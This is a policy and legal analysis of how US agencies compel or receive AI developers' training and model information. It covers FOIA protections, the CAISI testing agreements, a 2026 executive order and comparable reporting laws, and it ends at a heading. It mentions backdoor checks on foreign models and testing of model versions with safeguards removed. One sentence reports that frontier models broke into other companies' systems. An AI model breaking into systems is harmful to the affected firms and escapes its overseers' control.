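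An agency can withhold information under FOIA's Exemption 4 only if the information is commercial. Under a 2016 amendment, the agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects.

A March 2026 ruling about Tesla is the closest guide to the harm requirement. The Washington Post had sought records from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration on crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge let the agency withhold Tesla's software versions and crash narratives on grounds of competitive harm. But the agency had not proved that releasing data on the conditions Tesla's systems are designed for would cause such harm.

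FOIA Advisor explains that the agency also wrongly withheld other manufacturers' information. Those manufacturers' requests for confidentiality were not enough without evidence of how each company actually treated its data. Tesla itself had supplied such evidence for at least some of its data. An AI developer therefore can't rely on marking its information "confidential", or on BIS knowing that AI companies are generally secretive.

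The meaning of "commercial" became a bigger problem in July 2025, when the Ninth Circuit ordered the Labor Department to release 16,755 withheld reports in which federal contractors described the makeup of their workforces. Judge Johnstone (2025) wrote for the court in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* that information is commercial if it is made to be bought and sold or describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. The number of guards at a security company affects how much work it can sell, but so do wages and schedules, and the court found the link between headcount and sales too indirect to make the reports commercial.

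A journalist could make the same argument about the number of chips in a developer's cluster, which affects how much AI service the company can sell but doesn't reveal its sales. The developer would have a better claim for its red-team results, because Johnstone cites an earlier decision treating records of products' health and safety performance as commercial. Customer names and business forecasts also qualify as commercial, which helps cloud providers and would protect a planned run if the notice described a future product. Security arrangements are harder to fit into the definition, though releasing them could do the most damage. To protect them, BIS needs Exemption 3 or a valid decision to classify the information, which would bring in Exemption 1.

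If BIS decided to release the report, the developer could sue to stop it. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed such suits, often called reverse-FOIA suits, under the APA. If Commerce had collected the report under ECRA, that law's exemption from APA review would probably hinder the suit.

### Officials, other agencies, Congress and allies

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets and certain other business information without legal authority. It applies to both compelled and voluntary submissions. Offenders can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and must be removed from their jobs. But a valid law or regulation can authorize disclosure, and the Act may add little protection where Exemption 4 does not apply. In the workforce case, the trial court found that the Act did not independently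 protect the reports (Blutstein, 2023, *Court opinion issued Dec. 22, 2023*).

The Trade Secrets Act covers someone "being" a federal officer or employee, so it may not cover an official who leaves for a rival laboratory and discloses the developer's plans there. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act applies to "any person", so it would be the better basis for a prosecution.

BIS can probably share the report with other agencies. An earlier version of section 705 expressly barred disclosure of one office's price-control records to most other federal agencies, but Congress removed that paragraph in 1992, and the remaining text has no such bar. The Justice Department's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* interpreted the secrecy clause in an older export law the same way, as a limit on disclosure to the public. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the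 penalties for unlawful disclosure also apply to employees of the agency that receives the information, but they do not stop that agency from using a report to investigate the developer.

The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can get an ECRA report by asking for it, and the full committee can make confidential material public if it decides that secrecy is against the national interest. Section 705(d) of the DPA does not mention Congress, but a committee could subpoena a DPA report, and the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause would protect a member who read it aloud in a hearing.

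The rules on sharing reports with foreign governments are less clear. A secrecy clause elsewhere in the DPA chapter of the U.S. Code expressly allows officials to give allies information when national security requires it. Section 705(d) has no such permission, so a developer could argue that Congress did not intend BIS to share training reports with bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. BIS could try to use the national-defense exception. ECRA's clause requires Commerce to withhold reports from "public disclosure", which leaves more room for a confidential exchange between governments. Under either law, American penalties would offer little protection against a leak by a foreign official.

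### Lawsuits and hackers

Section 705(d) protects only information that the government obtained, so an investigator or someone suing the developer may demand the developer's own copy. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission obtain a company's file copies of its confidential census reports. Congress then amended the census law to protect such copies, but it has added nothing similar to section 705(d). The developer would have to ask the judge for a protective order limiting who could see the material.

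Penalties for officials who disclose information don't deter foreign hackers. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary. A year later, BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, proposed to collect training-run notices by email. An agency that wants information about the location and security of the country's largest clusters needs a safer way to receive it, and should consider whether it needs every detail in one file.

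### Turning a promise into property

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret recognized by state law is property protected by the Constitution's Takings Clause, so the government must pay for it if disclosing it amounts to a taking. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides registered, and the result for each set of data depended on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality when Monsanto submitted it.

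Before October 1972, the pesticide law contained no promise of secrecy, and the Court did not treat the Trade Secrets Act as one, so Monsanto had no takings claim for data it submitted in that period. From October 1972 until September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law limited the agency's power to disclose or use it. Going beyond those limits could be a taking. After September 1978, the law specified in advance how the agency could use and release data, so companies that submitted it in exchange for registration could not claim a taking.

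Section 705(d) resembles the law of the middle period in *Monsanto*, especially if the developer has requested confidentiality. The government would point out that the national-defense exception gave the developer notice that disclosure was possible. The developer could reply that BIS forced it to report, whereas Monsanto chose to submit data in return for permission to sell a pesticide. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) supports that reply, because the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which growers had to give up property.

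A successful claim would normally bring compensation after the disclosure rather than an order preventing it. The developer would also have to prove that it had lost a trade secret and how much the secret was worth. A training method might qualify as a trade secret, but the location of a data center visible from the road would not.

### Protections for volunteered and statistical information

Congress has given some volunteered information stronger protection. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, a company can send the Department of Homeland Security nonpublic information about the security of critical infrastructure, with a written statement that the submission is voluntary and that the company expects protection. The information is then exempt from FOIA, and nobody can use it directly in a civil suit against the company unless the company consents. A report does not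 qualify if the agency used its legal powers to compel it or if the company sent it only to the Commerce Department.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 similarly protects "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures that companies share with the government. These could include a technique hackers used to try to steal model weights, but not a plan for a training run. A stopgap funding law moved the Act's expiration date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). In November, banks, utilities and other industries were asking Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If the Act lapses, a saving clause that section 705(d) lacks will continue to protect information companies shared beforehand.

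A developer can also share information with a federal laboratory under a cooperative research and development agreement. The governing statute protects confidential business information that the developer provides, and courts have accepted the statute under Exemption 3, according to the Justice Department's July list.

The federal statistical-confidentiality law (CIPSEA) covers both compelled and voluntary answers if an agency collects them under a pledge to use them only for statistics. It has the toughest penalties, but it would defeat the purpose of most training-run reports because BIS could not use a company's answers to decide whether to regulate that company. BIS could publish industry totals, but with only a handful of companies reporting, even those might reveal what individual companies were doing.

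| Protection | Compelled or voluntary | What triggers it | Main exceptions | Penalty for unlawful disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA section 705(d) | Information obtained under section 705, including compelled reports | The company's request, or BIS's own decision | Withholding would harm national defense | Up to $10,000 and one year in prison |
| ECRA's clause | Both | Automatic for export-control reports | National interest; access for Congress and its auditors | None in the clause |
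| FOIA Exemption 4 | Both | Commercial or financial information that the company keeps private | No foreseeable harm from release | None |
| Trade Secrets Act | Both | Automatic for covered business information | Disclosure authorized by law | Fine, up to one year in prison, loss of job |
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act | Voluntary | Submission to Homeland Security with the required statement | Congress; criminal investigations | Fine, up to one year in prison, loss of job |
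| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Voluntary | Sharing a threat indicator or defensive measure as the Act provides | Cybersecurity and certain criminal investigations | Sanctions under agency procedures |
| CIPSEA | Both | A pledge of exclusively statistical use | The company's informed consent | Up to $250,000 and five years in prison |

### What to mark when filing

The developer should request confidential treatment under section 705(d) at the top of the April 15 notice and repeat the request in every later answer, including minor clarifying emails. It should separately mark the passages it considers exempt under FOIA Exemption 4 and briefly explain why each is commercial. Under Commerce's FOIA rules, those markings normally expire after ten years unless the developer justifies a longer period. Marking facts the developer has already published would only make its other claims less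 believable.

Preparing the evidence early also helps. A short sworn statement could describe who inside the company can see the information, which confidentiality agreements cover it, and what a competitor could do with it. Security details should go in a separate attachment, so that BIS can restrict access to them and send the rest to officials who need it. The developer should ask for an encrypted channel before sending that attachment.

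Labeling a compulsory report as voluntary critical-infrastructure information won't protect it. If the developer also wants to warn the government about an attempted theft of its weights, it should send that warning separately, using the channel and statement that the relevant law requires.

Finally, a company has to watch for a letter from Commerce saying that someone has requested its information under FOIA. Agencies generally have to give companies a chance to object before releasing information that might fall under Exemption 4. In the workforce case, the Labor Department released the reports of every contractor that did not object.

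## Voluntary testing agreements in place of mandated reports

BIS never finalized the quarterly rule, so the notice that the California developer files in April 2027 is hypothetical. In practice, developers have mostly given the government information about their models through voluntary agreements. These agreements let officials test the models, which the rule would not have done, but they reveal much less than the rule would have about where and when companies train.

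### From the safety institute to CAISI

In the summer of 2024 the Commerce Department was pursuing both agreements and compulsory reports. On August 29, thirteen days before BIS proposed its rule, Commerce's U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

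Executive Order 14110 led to both the institute and the proposed rule. Trump's revocation of that order left the rule unfinished, but the memoranda could continue because they depended only on the companies' consent.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick refounded the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. But CAISI kept the institute's main job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also had to look for backdoors in foreign AI systems and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick's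 list of tasks does not mention training runs or computing clusters.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so evaluators can test what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" under updated memoranda, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

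NIST's announcements do not mention a deadline for handing over a model or a penalty for keeping one back.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave security agencies most of the responsibility for a new testing program. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to create secret benchmarks of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies.

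This trigger depends on a model's hacking ability, which nobody can measure until there is a model to test. Biden's order instead used training compute, which a developer can calculate before a run begins. Because the benchmarks are classified, developers may not know in advance whether their models will qualify, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would presumably not qualify, although CAISI could still test it by agreement.

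The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether a model under development was covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose those partners together, partly to help critical infrastructure operators strengthen their defenses. The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the public might wait longer.

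A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the security agencies must consult. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico describing the shorter period as a victory for the AI industry.

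Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports. The disclaimer also does not mention reporting, so BIS could send developers a section 705 survey without contradicting it. But the order gives officials no new power to demand information, and Trump named no particular statute as the source of his authority to issue it.

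### The unpublished framework

The framework was due on August 1. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results, according to Rozen's Reuters article *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026).

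On August 4, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed the framework in Washington. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Senate Democrats criticized "unpredictable" governance, according to the headline of *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026).

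A coalition from the left and right was still asking for the framework's publication in September, and CBS News confirmed on September 10, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that it had not appeared. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The order's plan fits those developers badly because a company that publishes its model weights gives up control over who uses them.

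The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether a participating company may also share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models before release.

Another complaint is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu argues that no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while government agencies still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An extra assessor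 would add time and cost, but the research centers already have secure facilities and defense contracts.

### A "morally binding" accord and a weaker CAISI

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate accord on safety controls. Each company promised robust internal controls, an independent outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Those reports go to the company's own directors, so the accord does little to replace reports to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text suggests that Congress or regulators might eventually turn the steps into law. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to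 an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

The same investigation described serious problems at CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its research, which members of Congress began asking about in August. Two former officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others hope being closer to the President will bring the center more influence and money.

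The center's mandate has barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations among its tasks. It also announces an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The center did not need an agreement for that assessment because Z.ai had published the model's weights.

### What officials learn from agreements

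The public descriptions of the agreements and the 2026 order can be compared with BIS's 2024 proposal:

| What officials want to know | BIS's 2024 proposal | Agreements and the 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which large training runs are planned or under way | Notices of all runs above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months | Whatever a developer chooses to reveal about a model under development |
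| Who has the largest clusters | Notices of clusters above the capacity threshold | No stated requirement |
| How companies protect model weights | Follow-up questions | No stated requirement; the order's security terms concern the government's access to the model |
| What a model can do | Results of tests the company had already run | The government's own tests, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
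| What companies that prefer not to take part are doing | The same reports, with criminal penalties for willful refusal | Nothing |

Suppose the California developer finishes its summer run in 2027 and plans to give the model to trusted partners on November 1. If it allows the full 30 days, officials get the model on October 2. Under the proposed rule, BIS would have received notice of the run on April 15, 170 days earlier and before training began. An official could then have asked about the security of the cluster or the weights while the answers could still affect the run.

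Models that companies never release are a bigger gap. The framework counts its access period back from a planned release to trusted partners, so the period might never begin for a developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research. CAISI has tested unreleased models, which suggests that some companies share them anyway, but neither NIST's announcements nor the order sets a deadline for sharing them.

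The agreements are better than mandated reports for finding out what a model can do. BIS would have had to rely on each company's choice of tests, whereas CAISI can run its own. Mandated reports would also help with testing, because a small testing office could plan its staff and equipment much better if it knew months ahead which models were coming.

### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary testing point out that it needs no new law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, favors having laboratories give models with materially new capabilities to CAISI a few weeks before release. The government could then identify threats and coordinate a response through existing channels. The institute fears that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

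Voluntary agreements have so far moved faster than mandated reporting. CAISI and its predecessor completed more than 40 evaluations in the period when BIS received no quarterly reports. NIST also describes the 2026 agreements as flexible enough to adapt quickly to advances in AI, whereas BIS would normally have to propose a new rule and take comments before changing its reporting threshold.

Agreements also avoid most of the legal disputes over compelled reports. A developer that consents to a test has little reason to sue over the meaning of section 705, and it would have difficulty arguing that the test was an unreasonable search or compelled speech. Industry also supports the approach. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, called CAISI the right place for evaluations.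 OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

Voluntary testing depends on companies wanting to cooperate. They have good reason to when a test might catch a dangerous flaw before customers find it. A developer that expected a bad result, or that was training a model it did not want officials to know about, would have much less reason to volunteer. Forty successful evaluations are good evidence that voluntary testing works for willing companies, but little evidence that it would work for unwilling ones.

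### Is it really voluntary?

Some critics think the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favors technological progress, calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Conner makes this argument at length in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

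The argument rests mainly on events in June and July. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic took both offline. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said officials had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad release, and the model came out the next day.

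Conner argues that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI delayed a product until officials were satisfied, much as a company that needs a license would. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, also attributes the limited release to government pressure and warns that such restrictions could help Chinese competitors.

Critics also object to how officials use this power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of licensing because officials restricted Anthropic's models after release, without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Under an ordinary licensing law, companies would at least know what standard to meet. Conner worries about favoritism, such as an administration that could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before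 an election while rejecting the Democratic National Committee. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under an unpublished framework.

A contributor to Just Security replies that the order's key provisions are voluntary and that it cites no statute that could support a permit requirement, so courts would quickly stop officials who tried to impose one. That is probably right about a formal permit, but informal pressure is harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to delay a launch may have no final agency action for a court to review. Pressure based on a threat of export controls would be harder still to challenge, because Congress has exempted those controls from review under the Administrative Procedure Act.

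Defenders can add that GPT-5.6's broad release was delayed by only 13 days and that the danger was real. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Even Conner accepts that a different administration might have acted against Mythos. He wants Congress to set rules for temporary restrictions, including public disclosure and judicial review. Members of Congress have already introduced bills that would make some testing mandatory.

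"Licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 episode reasonably well, since OpenAI waited for approval that no law required. The term less clearly fits the finished framework, because both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases came before August and outsiders cannot read the document to see whether it continues the same practice. The threat behind it also has less legal force than commercial force, because there are doubts about whether remote use of a model counts as an export.

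The debate over licensing is about releases. Even a strict licensing system would leave officials uninformed about training if it applied only when a company wanted to launch a model. Officials could use the same pressure to ask companies to notify them of training runs, but public accounts do not show that they have.

### What a company risks by refusing

The order does not penalize companies for staying out. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn clients of the law firm Skadden that a company that does so might be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or trusted-partner status. Companies evidently care about the contracts, because they were pitching ideas to the White House to keep receiving that money, according to the summary of Tucker (2026),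 *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

Ropes & Gray sees a longer-term risk that voluntary practices will become an expected standard of care. If a model that the government had never tested helped someone attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers could ask why its developer had refused a test that its competitors accepted. The developer would have to explain its decision to a jury, though it would not automatically be liable.

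The most serious threat is another export-control letter. Anthropic's models were under license requirements for up to 18 days, and a company with fewer resources might not recover from a similar interruption. A developer can read section 705 to work out the possible consequences of refusing a survey, but it has no comparable way to assess the risk of refusing an unpublished framework backed by an unstated threat.

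How much this matters depends on the company. One with large federal contracts and millions of foreign users has strong reason to avoid a quarrel with the Commerce Department. A well-funded startup that has neither, and keeps its model for its own use, risks very little from one. Officials might also know the least about this kind of developer.

Taking part carries risks too. Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the terms protecting their intellectual property before giving the government access. Employees may need security clearances to discuss the benchmarks, and critics complain in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that most laboratory staff lack them. A foreign developer might face objections at home if it gives its model to an American intelligence agency.

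A flaw that a developer reveals in a voluntary test could also become the reason for a compulsory order, because CAISI works with BIS, which relied on CAISI's assessment when it restricted Anthropic's models. Section 705(d) would not protect the test results, because it covers only information obtained under section 705. Before handing over a model, the developer should get written terms on who may use it, which agencies may see the results and when the government must delete its copy.

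## Other federal laws that compel technical data from companies

Voluntary agreements give officials no information about developers that don't join them. Chemical manufacturers and foreign-owned businesses cannot opt out of reporting, because Congress has required it since the 1970s. Other attempts to compel technical data have gone badly. A chemical-security program expired in 2023, a 2022 law on cyberattacks still had no final rule in November 2026, and a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners failed within about a month.

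### Notice before production

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, chemical companies must report what they have made and, separately, what they plan to make. The rule on past production, reproduced in eCFR's *TSCA Chemical Data Reporting Requirements*, was issued under section 8(a) of the Act, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demand the reports it "may reasonably require". A company generally has to report every four years if it made or imported at least 25,000 pounds of a covered chemical at one site in any year since the last reporting round. The threshold falls to 2,500 pounds for chemicals already subject to certain EPA rules, proposed rules or orders, according to eCFR. Biden's order similarly set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data.

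The reports cover production volumes, uses and the number of workers exposed. A company must supply what it knows or can reasonably find out. According to the rule's text on CustomsMobile, it must also keep the underlying records and let EPA officials copy them.

The closest existing equivalent to a notice of a planned training run is the *pre-manufacture notice*. A company must send one to EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a chemical new to the American market. The notice describes the chemical, its expected uses and volume, and how people might be exposed to it. The company must include any safety test results it has, but it doesn't have to run new tests for the notice. EPA's power to order testing comes from a different section of the Act. Congress evidently thought that a power to require reports did not include a power to require tests, which supports the narrow reading of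 section 705 on that point.

Developers who fear that a reporting duty will turn into a license can also cite this law, because the form it requires is still called a notice but now works much more like a permit application. Until 2016, a company could start production after 90 days if EPA had taken no action. Congress then amended the Act to make the company wait until EPA decides whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and EPA has often missed the 90-day deadline.

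### Declarations that inspectors can check

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 adds international inspection. The convention bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals it covers have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. An American plant that produces more than 30 metric tons of phosgene in a year, or expects to, must declare this to BIS, the office that proposed the quarterly AI reports.

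The plant declares last year's production and, separately, what it expects to produce next year. If it later plans additional work, the convention requires another declaration at least five days before that work begins. BIS's AI proposal did not require a similar notice for training runs that a developer decided on between quarterly notices.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's enforcement body, can visit declared plants above certain sizes. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative search warrant from a judge. If the inspection follows another country's allegation of a treaty violation at the plant, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Congress also let companies sue the United States for certain harm caused by the inspectors, including misuse of confidential business information.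 Similar provisions would address many of the Fourth Amendment and trade-secret objections to inspecting an AI data center.

The treaty took effect for the United States in April 1997, but companies had nothing to file until Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998 and Commerce issued its rules at the end of 1999.

### Compulsory reports for statistics

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) already requires companies to file quarterly reports under the International Investment and Trade in Services Survey Act of 1976. That act requires the President to run a "regular data collection program" on foreign investment. Much of the argument about whether section 705 allows repeated reports arises because it lacks that phrase.

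A company usually has to answer a BEA survey only if BEA contacts it. The exceptions, according to BEA's *Legal Authority and Confidentiality*, are the benchmark surveys, held every five years, and the survey of new foreign investment, both of which companies must answer even if BEA hasn't contacted them. The new-investment survey covers purchases that give a foreign owner at least 10 percent of an American business, according to Diaz Trade Law's *Foreign Investment Triggers BEA Reporting*, although a minimum cost and some exceptions apply. The response is due within 45 days of the deal, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. The benchmark surveys collect much more information, including sales, employees, property and the ultimate owners.

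In 2020 most late filers faced a civil penalty of $4,454 to $44,539. Holland & Knight's *Bureau of Economic Analysis Ramps Up Data Gathering* (2020) gives slightly higher figures for a quarterly report. Willful refusal could also bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison, the same maximum as in section 705. Large companies could afford those amounts, so the penalties alone probably don't explain why they file.

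Strict secrecy may help. BEA cannot give another agency access to a company's data for tax, investigative or regulatory purposes, and companies' reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Even the copies a company keeps are "immune from legal process", a protection section 705(d) lacks. BEA can still give limited help with security policy. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign deals for security risks, can request a report on foreign investment in an industry, and BEA must deliver it within 14 days, according to JD Supra.

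A training-run reporting law that copied all of BEA's secrecy rules would be easier for developers to accept but much less useful, because officials could not act on an individual company's report.

### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, tried to quickly compel data from cryptocurrency miners, which run large numbers of computers to earn digital coins. EIA estimated that miners used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity, according to Utility Dive, and the width of that range shows how little the agency knew. The Sierra Club (2024) supported a survey because Bitcoin mining had already raised prices and reliability risks on the Texas grid.

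EIA announced the survey on January 31, five days after BIS issued its first AI survey. It covered 82 mining companies, according to Rowe (2024) in *Texas Bitcoin miner sues feds over energy survey*, and answering was mandatory. EIA requested and received emergency clearance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instead of going through the usual comment periods.

The Paperwork Reduction Act allows emergency clearance only on limited grounds, such as a likelihood of public harm if the agency follows the usual procedure. EIA argued that a rising Bitcoin price was encouraging mining while cold weather strained the grid. EIA gave a reasonable explanation of why the data would be useful, but did not clearly show what harm would come from waiting until summer to get them.

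The mining company Riot Platforms and the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued EIA, OMB and the Energy Department in federal court in Waco on February 22. They argued that EIA had not justified skipping the normal process and that some of the information was proprietary. The next day Judge Alan Albright blocked the survey for 14 days, according to *NCLA Wins Order Blocking Dep't of Energy's Unlawful Demand* (2024) by the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented the miners. EIA then suspended the survey voluntarily.

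The parties settled on March 1, eight days after the suit began. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) calls the terms very favorable to the miners. EIA agreed to end the survey, destroy any answers it had received, and publish an ordinary notice in place of the emergency one, according to Blockworks' *EIA to drop emergency bitcoin miner survey following court battle*. The government also paid the travel costs of the miners' lawyers to Waco, Gray Reed reports.

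Lee Bratcher, the council's president, objected to the government "demanding—and promising to publish—sensitive business information" under threat of criminal penalties, in a statement published in Disruption Banking's *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue* (2024). Bratcher also accused the administration of attacking the industry for political reasons. A promise to keep the data confidential might not have prevented the suit, but it would have removed one of the miners' stronger objections.

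Judge Albright never decided whether EIA could make miners report, so the settlement doesn't limit the agency's statutory power or set a precedent for other courts. The case still shows a serious practical risk for BIS, because a developer could have challenged the plan to collect quarterly AI reports under the existing generic clearance without winning any argument about the Defense Production Act.

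### From miners to data centers

EIA moved more slowly on data centers. On March 25, 2026, it began three voluntary pilot studies after identifying 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area (EIA 2026). The same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked for a mandatory annual survey. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to EIA re Data Center Transparency* argues that EIA can already compel the data under the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974. That law covers businesses engaged in "major energy consumption", a description that fits large data centers well.

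EIA replied on April 9 that the pilots had to be voluntary under their existing clearance. It planned to develop a mandatory survey through the ordinary notice-and-comment process, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

EIA published the notice for an annual survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover about 1,400 data centers designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment and take respondents a total of 12,200 hours a year, or under nine hours per response. Comments are open until January 26, 2027. In the notice, EIA doesn't list the questions or say that answers would be mandatory, despite its April plan. EIA would publish only totals, under the federal statistical-confidentiality law.

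A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. That definition is clearer than BIS's reference to "data center networking", although it wouldn't treat two distant sites that train one model together as a single facility. According to the same article, a permitting bill passed by Congress would make EIA add computing loads to an existing electricity form. Congress had sent the bill to President Trump by December 2, according to *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (Patel, 2026).

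EIA's survey would easily cover the sites that matter for frontier AI. An H100 chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so a cluster of 100,000 chips, roughly the size at which BIS wanted reports, would draw 130 megawatts. A month-long training run there would use about 8 percent of what the cluster could consume in a year, and nobody could identify the run from an annual electricity total.

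*Information is Power* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require data centers to separate the electricity used for training from the electricity used for *inference* (running finished models for users). This would show officials which sites train models, but not how many models a site had trained or what those models could do.

### A popular program that expired

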